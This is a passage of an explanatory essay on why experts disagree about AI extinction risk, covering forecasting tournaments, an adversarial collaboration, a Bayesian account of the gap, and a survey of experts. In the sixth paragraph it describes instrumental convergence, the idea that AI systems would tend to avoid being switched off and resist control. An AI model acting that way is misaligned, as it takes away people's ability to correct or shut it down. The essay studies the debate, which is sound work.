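Experts have debated AI risk for far longer than any sample of the public has, but have converged much less. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held a tournament with 169 people. About half were experts on AI or other grave risks, and the rest were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events in the nearer future. They forecast alone and then in teams, and exchanged written arguments over several months, but neither group did much to persuade the other. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%.

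The institute followed this in 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

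The gap persists partly because the same evidence adds fewer percentage points to a very low probability than to a moderate one. Suppose both sides see evidence that is twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone at 20% should move to 33%, while someone at 0.12% should move to 0.24%. Both have doubled their odds, but the sceptic's estimate has risen by only 0.12 percentage points. To reach 20%, the sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't, and few arguments are that strong.

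The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing, as it was between the 2023 forum writer and the friend who had worked at DeepMind. The recruiters chose people who disagreed strongly, so their stubbornness may not be typical. Both projects predate most of the recent progress in AI, which may have changed some minds.

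Months of contact did not bring the experts' answers together, as it should have if they had mainly wanted to fit in with the people they were talking to. This suggests that many of these estimates were considered beliefs. Some participants may instead have stayed loyal to friends outside the project, since a safety researcher who returned with an estimate of 0.5% would have to justify it to them.

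Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests that ignorance is another cause of disagreement. Only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. This tendency is one of the main reasons people give for expecting AI to resist control. The experts who were least concerned about AI safety were the least familiar with such ideas. Even so, 78% of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

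Field's result is only a correlation, though it fits the view that sceptics simply haven't heard the argument. Worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, and an engineer who finds the subject silly is unlikely to learn its vocabulary. At Harvard, people who knew the arguments well did not start with clearly higher or lower estimates than those who knew little. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration heard the case for worry at length from people who believed it, and still put the risk at about one in 800.
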